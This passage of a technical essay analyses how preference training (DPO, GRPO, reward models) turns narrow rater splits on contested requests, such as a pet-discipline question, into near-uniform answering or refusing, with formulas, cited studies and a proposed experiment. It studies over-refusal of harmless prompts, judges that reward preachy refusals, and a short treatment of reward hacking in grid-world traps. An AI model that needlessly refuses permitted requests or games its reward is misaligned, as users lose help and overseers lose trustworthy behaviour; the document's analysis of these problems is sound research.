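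The trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 for coverage. The same model scored 27.3 when prompted to give several views, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with such a prompt. On a separate benchmark of social and political questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than the trained model, at 0.441 to 0.428. The advantage of training was therefore largest on data like the training set, whose reference views a language model generated and people then reviewed.

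This reward does not depend on whether a view is true or how many people hold it. If a false claim appears among the references, the policy earns less reward for leaving it out, so it may learn to present settled questions as open. To avoid this, the policy should survey values but state facts plainly. A response on disciplining pets can describe different moral views and still say directly which methods injure animals. The developer can test for false balance with questions that have well-established answers, counting how often the policy fails to give a conclusion or presents a refuted claim as a reasonable position. Some of these questions should touch on politically sensitive topics, where false balance is most likely.

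People can disagree even about an answer that presents several views. CoVal's participants, for example, wanted the same response to include a moral objection and keep a neutral tone.

### How judges can undo the training

If an AI judge supplies the reward, the policy learns to give whichever kind of third answer the judge scores highest. Zhang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the pet question, tested this on underspecified requests. Responses covering several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of ten and clarifying questions averaged 6.94, although both are legitimate. If a developer divided these scores by ten and used them as rewards with beta = 0.1, the gap would multiply the odds of covering several interpretations rather than asking a clarifying question by about 4.7.

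The same pattern appeared in the 50 divisive WildBench prompts described earlier. Six were underspecified requests that one of the models had answered with a clarifying question, and that reply lost in five cases. The sample is tiny, but the result fits those of Zhang, Knox and Choi, whose ordinary reward model also struggled to recognize useful questions.

The judges' preference for complying over refusing, covered in the section on filtering, would also push the policy from Response C back toward Response A. When both responses were refusals, judges preferred those that suggested a solution (74% wins, 22% losses) and rejected those that clearly stated an inability to help (22% wins, 71% losses). These preferences could favor Response C over a bare refusal. But judges also preferred refusals that criticized the user (65% wins, 25% losses), even though the Model Spec discourages preaching.

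Partial answers have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues scored the same kinds of response with six reward models, including GPT-4o as a judge. The models often ranked partial compliance last, although people preferred it to every kind of refusal. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer should repeat the tests on its current judge.

Before training, the developer can write a matched set of third answers for requests where the specification clearly calls for one, then check that the judge prefers them to A and B. For clarifying questions, the judge should see a simulated user reply and the final answer. For partial answers, the rubric should list the details that the response must leave out, so that the judge doesn't mark it down for omitting them. If the judge still prefers the wrong kind of answer, more training will move the policy further from the kind that the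 raters accepted.

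## Limiting policy optimization where raters disagreed

As the first section showed, a reward model that predicts the 60/40 split on the pet question exactly can still produce a policy that answers about 98% of the time. Better labels can't prevent this, because the exaggeration comes from policy training. To give a narrow majority less influence, a developer has to change the reward or the penalty used in that training.

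### Why a calibrated reward isn't enough

Written out for a single prompt, the training objective from the first section is:

Σ π(y) r(y) − beta × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The probabilities must add up to 1, which adds a constant c to the condition for a maximum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives:

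r(y) − beta × [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + c = 0

If we write this for A and for B and subtract, the constants cancel, leaving the log-odds of A over B higher than the starting model's by (r_A − r_B) / beta. A calibrated reward model has a margin of log(p / (1 − p)), so:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/beta)

With beta = 0.1, this gives the multipliers used in the earlier sections, such as 1.5^10 (about 58) for soft labels and about 2,100 for the majority votes of five-person panels. The multiplier equals the raters' odds of 1.5 only when beta is 1. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives A rather than B, starting from even odds.

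| Reward model's prediction for A | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 68% | 68% | 82% | 99.95% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.99% |

Even with a beta of 1, the policy matches the raters only if the starting model is equally likely to give either response. If the starting model declines 99 times for every time it answers, the optimal policy answers 1.5% of the time with a beta of 1 and 37% of the time with a beta of 0.1.

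### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the policy virtually disregards minority preferences. They point out that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, the optimal policy gives the majority's response every time, even if raters split 51/49.

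The starting model can also cause collapse. If it gives a particular response zero probability, no finite reward can make the trained model produce that response. When Xiao and colleagues generated random pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, the starting model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer responses generally have much lower probabilities.

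Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, −Σ π(y) log π(y). The optimal policy then gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, so the odds of A over B are 1.5 whatever the starting model preferred. But the KL penalty also keeps the output readable, and without it one trained policy sometimes repeated the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the penalty for responses that are very unlikely under the starting model and use the entropy bonus for the rest.

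With a beta of 1, this version reduced the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. The preferences still differed substantially, and the test compares the policy with a reward model rather than with people. The version also had drawbacks in one Llama setting with a beta of 0.1, where average response length rose from 131 to 256 and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 5.48 to 6.17.

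*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. It proposes dividing each reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. If two outcomes had rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the policy would produce them 60% and 40% of the time.

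It isn't obvious that a developer should want a 60/40 policy. A pet owner who asked the same question twice might get an answer and then a refusal, which neither group of raters asked for. I think there is a better case for the more modest aim of having a three-to-two vote move the policy much less than a unanimous one. A response that 40% of raters consider a violation may also be a worse choice than one that almost nobody objects to.

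### Penalizing the spread

If the reward model predicts a spread as well as a mean, the developer can subtract a multiple of the spread from each response's reward:

adjusted reward = μ − λσ

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another option is to train on a low quantile, such as the reward that only 10% of raters would score below. For a normal distribution, using the 10% quantile is the same as setting λ = 1.28, and using the 1% quantile is the same as setting λ = 2.33.

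Suppose that for the pet question, the reward model gives A, which answers, a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 1.5. It gives C, the partial answer from the previous section, a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.3, and it gives B, which declines, a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2. These values are invented. The last column again uses beta = 0.1.

| Training reward | A (answers) | C (partial answer) | B (declines) | Effect on the optimal policy's odds |
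|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A becomes 55 times as likely relative to B |
| Mean minus half the spread | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.50 | B becomes 12 times as likely relative to A |
| 10% quantile | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.34 | B becomes 310,000 times as likely relative to A |
| 1% quantile | −2.49 | 0.10 | 0.13 | B becomes 250 billion times as likely relative to A |

With a penalty of half the spread, the winner changes from A to C, and A also scores below the refusal. If the policy never produced anything like C, the same penalty would train it to refuse. Once λ exceeds 2, the refusal beats even the partial answer. The penalty isn't neutral between the two camps, because a refusal that everyone finds mediocre has a small spread and so loses little. On a request where many raters consider refusing a serious failure, the refusal would have a wide spread too, and the penalty would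 favor it less.

Another problem, shown in the last column, is that a spread penalty changes which response the policy moves toward without necessarily making the policy move less. Under the 1% quantile, training favors the refusal far more strongly than it ever favored the answer.

When raters split into two groups, a low quantile can also depend on only the minority. If 40% of raters give A a very low reward, any quantile below 40% depends only on those raters' rewards. Using the 10% quantile in effect gives a veto to any group with more than a tenth of the raters, and using the 1% quantile gives one to almost anyone. A developer might accept that when raters disagree about instructions on building weapons, but probably not when they disagree about tone.

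Votes alone don't determine the scale of the spread, so a fixed λ has no consistent meaning across prompts unless the developer also has grades or anchor labels.

### Evidence for risk-averse choices

Siththaranjan and colleagues reported the earliest result for preference data with hidden context. In the test with trick prompts described earlier, they counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response in a pair above the safe one. They also measured how accurately the model predicted which response people found more helpful on ordinary requests.

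| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
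| Categorical, scored by the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the categorical model, switching to the quantile more than halved the failures without reducing helpfulness accuracy. But Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models' rankings and didn't train a policy on them. The safe response was the correct choice in every trick pair, and the helpfulness test used ordinary requests, so neither test would reveal a reward model that scored refusals too highly on borderline requests like the pet question.

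Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, have more recent evidence from human raters. Their method doesn't retrain the policy. It generates several responses to each prompt and chooses one using this score, where R is a rater's rating and a controls the degree of caution:

V = −(1/a) × log(average of e^(−aR))

Low ratings have the most influence on V. With a = 1, the panel's ratings of A on the pet question (6, 6, 5, 2 and 3) have a mean of 4.4 but a V of only 3.2, while B's ratings have a mean of 5.4 and a V of 5.0. The most successful version of the method finds all the responses whose V is close to the best, then picks the one with the smallest spread.

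One group of raters supplied the ratings used to choose responses, and a separate group judged the results. On the 20% of prompts where raters disagreed most, the average rating was 7.62 when choosing by the mean and 8.34 with the cautious rule, while the average spread was 1.00 and 0.65 respectively. When prompts were grouped by level of disagreement, the cautious choice won 51 comparisons, tied 45 and lost 4 in the most disputed group. In the least disputed group, it won 11, tied 80 and lost 9.

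Zou and colleagues offer a statistical reason why avoiding spread would raise the average rating. When ratings vary widely, a high average from a few raters is more likely to be luck. Part of the benefit may therefore come from better estimates of quality rather than from respecting the minority. The rule can also choose only among responses the model has already produced, whereas training a policy on the same score would search for new ways to raise it.

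### Raising beta or capping the reward

A developer can keep the ranking and limit how far the policy moves. The optimal policy depends on the rewards only through r / beta, so raising beta tenfold on a prompt has the same effect as dividing all its rewards by ten. On the pet question, a beta of 0.18 limits the rise in A's odds to tenfold.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use a separate beta for each prompt for a different purpose. They want a model that solves more problems when it gets several attempts, so they train it less on problems it already solves reliably. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that optimizing the chance of at least one success in k attempts has the same optimal policy as ordinary training with:

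beta for the prompt = beta / (k × (1 − s)^(k − 1))

Here s is the optimal policy's success rate on that prompt. When k is above 1, beta becomes very large as s approaches 1. A developer could replace this formula with one based on rater disagreement, because changing beta is equivalent to rescaling the reward as long as beta is the same for every response to a prompt. Matrenok and colleagues also put the prompt's beta directly into the DPO loss. On the pet question, this would set a firm limit only with soft labels, because training on a hard label has no stopping point.

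The drawback is that beta applies to every difference between responses to the prompt. Raters may disagree about whether to answer the pet question but all agree that a response shouldn't contain false claims about animals. A high beta would weaken the training against those claims too.

A cap is more selective. With a cap of 0.8 on the invented rewards above, A and C tie, and training leaves the starting model's odds between them unchanged. Both responses still beat B by 0.2, which raises their odds against it about sevenfold at a beta of 0.1. To allow at most a tenfold change between any two responses, the developer would limit the gap between the highest and lowest rewards to 0.23. The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so it makes sense to set the cap relative to a reward on the same prompt, such as the average for the starting model's responses. Capping the labels instead is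 less effective than it looks. The 60% limit that Bai and colleagues put on their AI judge's probabilities still permits the 58-fold rise.

### Discounts that cancel out

GRPO doesn't train on rewards directly. It first converts the reward of each response in a group to an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a group consists of A, C and B with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the developer multiplies all three rewards by 0.1 because the prompt is contested, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages do not change. Subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect either, because the mean falls by that amount too.

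A penalty that differs between responses does change the advantages. Subtracting half of each response's spread makes them −1.31 for A, 0.20 for B and 1.11 for C.

To discount a whole prompt, the developer should multiply its advantages by a weight after normalization. Huang and colleagues apply their consistency weight at a similar point, scaling the gradient from each sample rather than its reward. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as it usually is in GRPO, a weight of 0.1 on the advantages makes the penalty ten times as strong relative to the advantage term. Some recent training methods omit the KL penalty, in which case a small weight only slows the policy's movement toward the response with the highest reward.

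Another option is to change the normalization. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the standard method with dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch and with not dividing at all. A discount on one prompt still takes effect under both alternatives, but if the batch's standard deviation is used, the discount also slightly changes the scale for every other prompt.

Normalization causes a more basic problem because it discards some of the information in calibrated rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. A's advantage over B is then the same whether the margin is 0.41 or 2.2, so soft labels and majority labels would train the policy identically on that pair. Larger groups keep some information about how the gaps compare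 with each other, but not about their overall size.

GRPO's updates are noisiest when the responses to a prompt earn similar rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on this noise that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. Other things being equal, if the rewards for one prompt have a tenth of the standard deviation of another's, the bound is 100 times higher. Two refusals that differ by one adjective can therefore produce a large and mostly random update. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that standard normalization also biases policies that state probabilities toward overconfident predictions about uncertain outcomes. Removing the division by the standard deviation leaves the training signal approximately unbiased. This matters if a developer wants the policy to tell users how divided people are.

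The 58-fold figure therefore doesn't carry over directly to GRPO. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the policies GRPO converges to combine the starting model with preferences in a fundamentally different way from the standard objective. A developer using GRPO can use the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect, but needs to measure its size.

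### Telling a rater split from model ignorance

All these limits require a signal that a prompt is contested. Developers often use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained with different random seeds or on different samples of the data, and treat disagreement between the models as uncertainty. This disagreement measures how much the models have left to learn, not how much raters disagree. If five reward models have all learned the pet question well, they will all predict 60%, and the ensemble will show no disagreement about a request that divides people.

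The variance of a vote separates into two parts:

total variance = variance of the models' predictions + average of q(1 − q)

Here q is each model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A. The table compares the pet question with an unfamiliar request on which the average prediction is also 60%.

| | Pet question | Unfamiliar request |
|---|---|---|
| Five models' predictions | 60% each | 30%, 45%, 60%, 75%, 90% |
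| Variance between models | 0 | 0.045 |
| Average predicted disagreement among raters | 0.24 | 0.195 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The totals are identical, so a developer who looked only at the average prediction would treat the two requests the same way. More labels would help only with the unfamiliar request, and until the developer has them, it makes sense to stop the policy from exploiting a reward that may be wrong.

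*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring a model's epistemic uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, an ensemble of lightly retrained models, random dropout in a DPO policy, and a Bayesian version of the final layer. No method was consistently best, and the choice of method mattered less than the model's size and starting point. The methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

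The reward models in an ensemble can differ by a constant and appear to disagree even when they rank every response the same way, because adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't affect its training loss. Adding a loss term that keeps rewards centered near zero prevents this.

*RewardUQ* assumes a single true reward function and treats all remaining disagreement as noise in the votes, so its confidence intervals can't show whether raters fall into opposing groups. It also doesn't test whether better intervals lead to better policies.

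Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses both kinds of uncertainty during training:

score = μ / (1 + λ(a × σ_model + b × σ_rater))

σ_model is the spread across an ensemble of value estimates, σ_rater is the spread across annotators, and a and b are their weights. Singha tested the method mainly in small grid worlds containing trap squares, which offered an attractive reward but worked against the true goal.

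| Version of the method | Visits to the trap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.2 |
| Measures the ensemble's spread but doesn't use it | 14.8 |
| Measures both spreads but doesn't use them | 13.5 |
| Discounts by the annotators' spread | 9 |
| Discounts by the ensemble's spread | 4 |
| Discounts by both | About 0 |

Measuring uncertainty barely helped until the agent's objective included it, and neither spread was enough alone. Singha suggests that an ensemble can wrongly agree on a misleading reward while the annotators' disagreement still warns of it. However, Singha simulated the three annotators and made one give erratic rewards specifically for the traps, so disagreement marked bad rewards by design. On the pet question, disagreement marks a difference in values, and neither camp's reward is a trap. The experiments also included simulated walking robots, but no language models.

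The formula itself transfers poorly to reward models, because dividing a negative reward makes it larger. With the invented means and spreads for the pet question, no ensemble term, and λ × b set to 1, the scores are 0.40 for A, 0.62 for C and 0.50 for B, so C wins. Subtracting 2 from every mean doesn't change what raters prefer, but the scores become −0.40 for A, −0.92 for C and −1.17 for B, and A wins because it has the widest spread. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean avoids this problem.

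New responses have no human ratings, so Zou and colleagues also tested a substitute for the spread in raters' scores. They reworded each response without changing its meaning and measured how much the reward varied across the versions. Across prompts, this variation had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most variation, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most. The measure is good enough for choosing which prompts to send to a panel, but it is a weaker basis for penalizing a response directly, since a reward model can be sensitive to wording on a question that nobody disputes.

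## Testing the trained policy on contested requests

Earlier sections give how often the policy would answer the pet question if training reached its optimum. Real training stops short of that optimum, and GRPO has a different optimum, so the developer has to sample the trained policy and count how often it answers.

### Holding out prompts and sampling responses

The test needs prompts that were not used in training and raters who labeled none of the training data. It should include contested requests and undisputed ones. For each prompt, the raters say which kinds of response they would accept and which they prefer. The kinds are answering, declining, asking a clarifying question and hedging. Hedging here means giving a partial answer, stating uncertainty or surveying several views.

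Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, offer a template. They wrote 2,262 scenarios in which a user asks for advice and has two courses of action. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario, and the team sampled 20 responses from each of 25 models. For every scenario they calculated:

gap = |share of people who chose an action − share of responses that recommended it|

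Where people split evenly, each model still gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on 1,618 moral dilemmas from an online forum, sampling each model once for every human judgment. The gap between GPT models' verdicts and people's averaged 25 percentage points overall and 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas, where the models often defaulted to one verdict, usually "acceptable". Neither study trained models on different labels, so we can't tell from them whether this uniformity comes from a labeling choice.

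Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, which suppresses clarifying questions and hedged answers. To test contested requests, a developer would need to remove that instruction from the template.

With ten votes and 20 responses, even a policy that matched a 60/40 split perfectly would show an average gap of about 15 points because of sampling noise.

A single response per prompt is weak evidence of how a policy handles a contested request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models, at several temperatures. On 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the responses didn't all fall into one category (refusal, partial compliance or compliance). Responses varied most where the boundary of harm was unclear. On copyright requests, the most common category covered 57% of responses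 on average, compared with 99% on self-harm requests.

Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per prompt, depending on the temperature, to find the most common behavior. Estimating how often the policy answers takes more samples. If it answers 60% of the time, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 responses and 5 with 100. The developer should also sample at the temperature users will get, since a temperature of 0 produces nearly the same response every time and so can't show how often the policy would answer users.

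### Sorting the responses

Most sorting errors occur in the middle categories. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted responses into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. Their agreement was 97% for refusals, 79% for compliance and 49% for partial refusals.

AI judges often mistake hedged answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) screened 218,901 responses that a judge had labeled as refusals and found that 36.5% probably weren't. Correcting the labels mattered most for two models that tended to give long, hedged answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a panel of three classifiers with three people on 50 responses. The panel matched the human label on all 39 responses where the people were unanimous. On the other 11, it disagreed with the human majority five times, each time by labeling the response a refusal.

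With a judge like these, a policy that had learned to give partial answers could appear to have learned to decline. Using fewer categories can hide the problem. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses three: direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering. Two AI judges agreed on 95.2% of the responses they both labeled, but the scheme has no category for a clarifying question or a partial answer. A developer who adds those categories should have two people check a sample from each category, including responses the judge labeled as refusals.

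### Comparing the rates with the votes and the intended rule

The same rates can be a success or a failure, depending on what the developer wants:

| Aim | What to measure | Result on the pet question that would meet the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect the raters' split | Share of answers among responses that either answer or decline | About 60% |
| Follow a ruling that the model should answer | Share of responses that answer | Close to 100% |
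| Follow a ruling that the model should answer in part | Share of responses like Response C | Close to 100% |
| Avoid responses that many people reject | Share of new raters in each camp who accept each response | High in both camps |

A policy that answers 98% of the time fails the first test and passes the second, so the developer should choose the aim before seeing the results. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison with human choices a "diagnostic" and don't argue that an assistant should pick its advice at random from the population's views. They point out, though, that a model advising millions of people pushes them all the same way if it always takes one side.

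To test against a ruling, the developer needs a rubric for each prompt. According to Guo and Wolfe, OpenAI checks such rubrics by having people label hypothetical responses as compliant or not, then confirming that a grader using the rubric assigns the same labels. When it doesn't, someone reviews whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. OpenAI's 596 prompts mostly cover simple, everyday situations, so a developer would have to write new rubrics for contested requests. To write one for the pet question, the developer must decide whether Response A complies.

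The developer should run the whole test on the starting model too. A policy that answers 60% of the time might match the raters only because it already answered at that rate before training.

Counting responses doesn't work well when nearly all of them are of one kind, because a sample of 100 can't reliably distinguish a rate of 98% from one of 99.95%. The developer can instead calculate how likely the trained policy and the starting model are to produce the exact text of A and of B. With DPO at a beta of 0.1, the log-odds of A over B should rise by about 4.1 under soft labels and 7.7 under five-person majority votes.

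### Rewording the requests and checking clear cases

A policy can have a sensible average refusal rate and still change its decisions when the wording changes slightly. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 harmless prompts that looked risky and wrote five paraphrases of each. For each prompt a model refused, they scored how differently it processed that prompt and the most similar prompts it accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of prompts, but the score exceeded the threshold for a serious inconsistency on 41% of Mistral's refusals and 0.4% of Qwen's.

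A developer can use a simpler measure, the gap between the highest and lowest answer rates across wordings, but this also needs many samples. Even if a policy answers 60% of the time under all six wordings of a request, the observed gap will typically be about 28 percentage points with 20 responses per wording, and about 12 with 100. People should also confirm that the paraphrases ask for the same thing. For example, replacing "physically discipline" with "hit" would change the pet question.

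Training can shift behavior on clear cases as well. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used DPO to train two versions of a model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 9.1 points in one version and 6.8 in the other. The drop was only 1.0 to 1.6 points on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, but 11.7 to 15.5 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which pairs them with similar-looking safe ones. The test set should therefore include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

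### Five treatments of disagreement compared

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of ways to handle disagreement. In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. The 1,761 prompt-response items had an average of 3.1 raters each, and raters gave different grades about 85% of the time.

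The team prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven uncensored open models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored their responses from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table gives the average change in score from before DPO. The study had 5,475 toxicity ratings, and the other label counts are approximate.

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
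|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. But keeping every rating also provided about three times as many labels as majority voting and 21 times as many as requiring unanimity. Requiring unanimity left so few examples that it might have had little effect even if unanimous labels were the best ones.

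Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both produce one label per item. Averaging did clearly better, even though it also loses disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three ratings of 3 do. Averaging still achieved 95% of the reduction from keeping every rating, so most of the benefit didn't depend on showing the model how raters were split.

The majority vote was also unusually weak in this study. Three raters using a five-point scale can easily give three different grades, and the study broke such ties at random. If half of all ratings fell on one grade, 20% on another and 10% on each of the other three, three independent raters would disagree 86% of the time, close to the observed rate, and give three different grades 31% of the time. With only two raters, any disagreement is a tie. Many of the majority labels were therefore one random rater's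 grade, which probably explains why majority voting did little better than using a single rating.

For ratings of 1, 2 and 5, the average rounds to 3, while the majority rule picks one of the three at random. This result is a good reason to average grades when panels are small and the scale has many points. It is much less relevant when five raters choose between two responses, because a tie is impossible.

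The outcome measure is limited too. Two people checked 50 of the AI judge's scores, with 85% agreement across toxicity and a second quality, emotional awareness. The researchers didn't report contested prompts separately or measure refusals, even though a model that declined every request would get an excellent toxicity score. They also generated responses at temperature 0, so the results can't show how often a model would take each side. Their only additional check was MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't detect needless refusals.

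### Other experiments that measure refusals

Few experiments vary the labels and then measure refusals. The closest is in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), which labeled the same 443 preference pairs in two ways. In one, a language model identified features of each request and response, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules then determined the winner. In the other, the same model picked the winner directly. The two methods produced different winners for 93 pairs.

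The researchers trained a policy on each set of labels with DPO, using five random seeds. They tested each policy on 1,319 harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts.

| Labels | Refused harmless prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Direct verdicts | 45.6% | 84.8% |

Changing the winner in about a fifth of the pairs shifted the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 5 points but had no detectable effect on the rate for toxic prompts, so a developer who tested only clearly harmful requests would have missed the difference.

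Neither set of labels came from a panel, however, so the experiment doesn't compare ways of handling a split panel. It also used pairs for which the rules had produced a winner, which could favor the rules. A pattern-matching program counted the refusals, and about two thirds or more of the responses to harmless prompts reached the 200-token limit, so fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more useful answers.

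Other studies vary how they treat votes but don't test whether a policy answers contested requests. *VPO* (2024) turns vote counts into soft targets for DPO and tests the policy's general response quality on AlpacaEval. The sexism study by Wang and colleagues included random subsets of the same size as its filtered ones, a control that Ali and colleagues' comparison lacks. It also duplicated high-agreement pairs in the training data, which had no detectable effect (an F1 of 0.826 against 0.821). But its models only classified posts and did not answer or refuse user requests.

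### An experiment that would separate the methods

A better experiment would collect five votes on each of 4,000 preference pairs and build every training set from those same votes. Each pair would contain a response that answers and one that declines. Half the pairs would be contested, with splits near 60/40, and half would be clear, with about 99% of raters on one side.

The choice of beta matters. At 0.1, every method below should give the majority's preferred kind of response to contested requests at least 98% of the time, so sampling would barely distinguish them. At 0.5, the predictions are far enough apart to test:

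| Training labels | Pairs | Beta | Predicted share of responses on the majority's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares as soft labels | 4,000 | 0.5 | 69% |
| One random vote per pair | 4,000 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Majority votes | 4,000 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Majority votes with a stronger penalty | 4,000 | 1 | 68% |
| Majority votes weighted by agreement | 4,000 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Unanimous votes only | 2,080 | 0.5 | 98% |
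| Vote shares on a random subset | 2,080 | 0.5 | 69% |

These figures are for requests whose labels split 60/40. They assume that the starting model answers and declines equally often, and that training reaches its optimum without the model memorizing individual labels. Every run should take the same number of training steps.

Comparing the last two rows separates the effect of filtering from the effect of having less data. If both runs give similar results, the filter's bias toward lopsided votes doesn't matter much in practice. The fourth row tests whether doubling beta, instead of using soft labels, can offset the overconfidence of majority labels. If it works, a developer who has only majority labels could get most of the benefit of soft labels without collecting the votes again.

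The test set would contain 200 contested prompts and 200 clear ones, with 20 new raters and 20 sampled responses for each prompt. The majority should favor declining on half of the contested prompts. Otherwise, a policy that became more willing to answer everything would appear to exaggerate the majority's view. People who don't know which labels a policy learned from should check how the responses were sorted.

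Five training runs per method would probably be enough, since refusal rates varied by only about 0.4 points between seeds in Lyu and Rahmani's experiment. The choice of prompts would add more uncertainty. If the share on the majority's side has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, its average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small compared with the predicted 13-point gap between soft labels and majority votes.

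A second round could train reward models on the same labels, then use those models to train policies with GRPO. GRPO's normalization might shrink or erase the differences seen under DPO.
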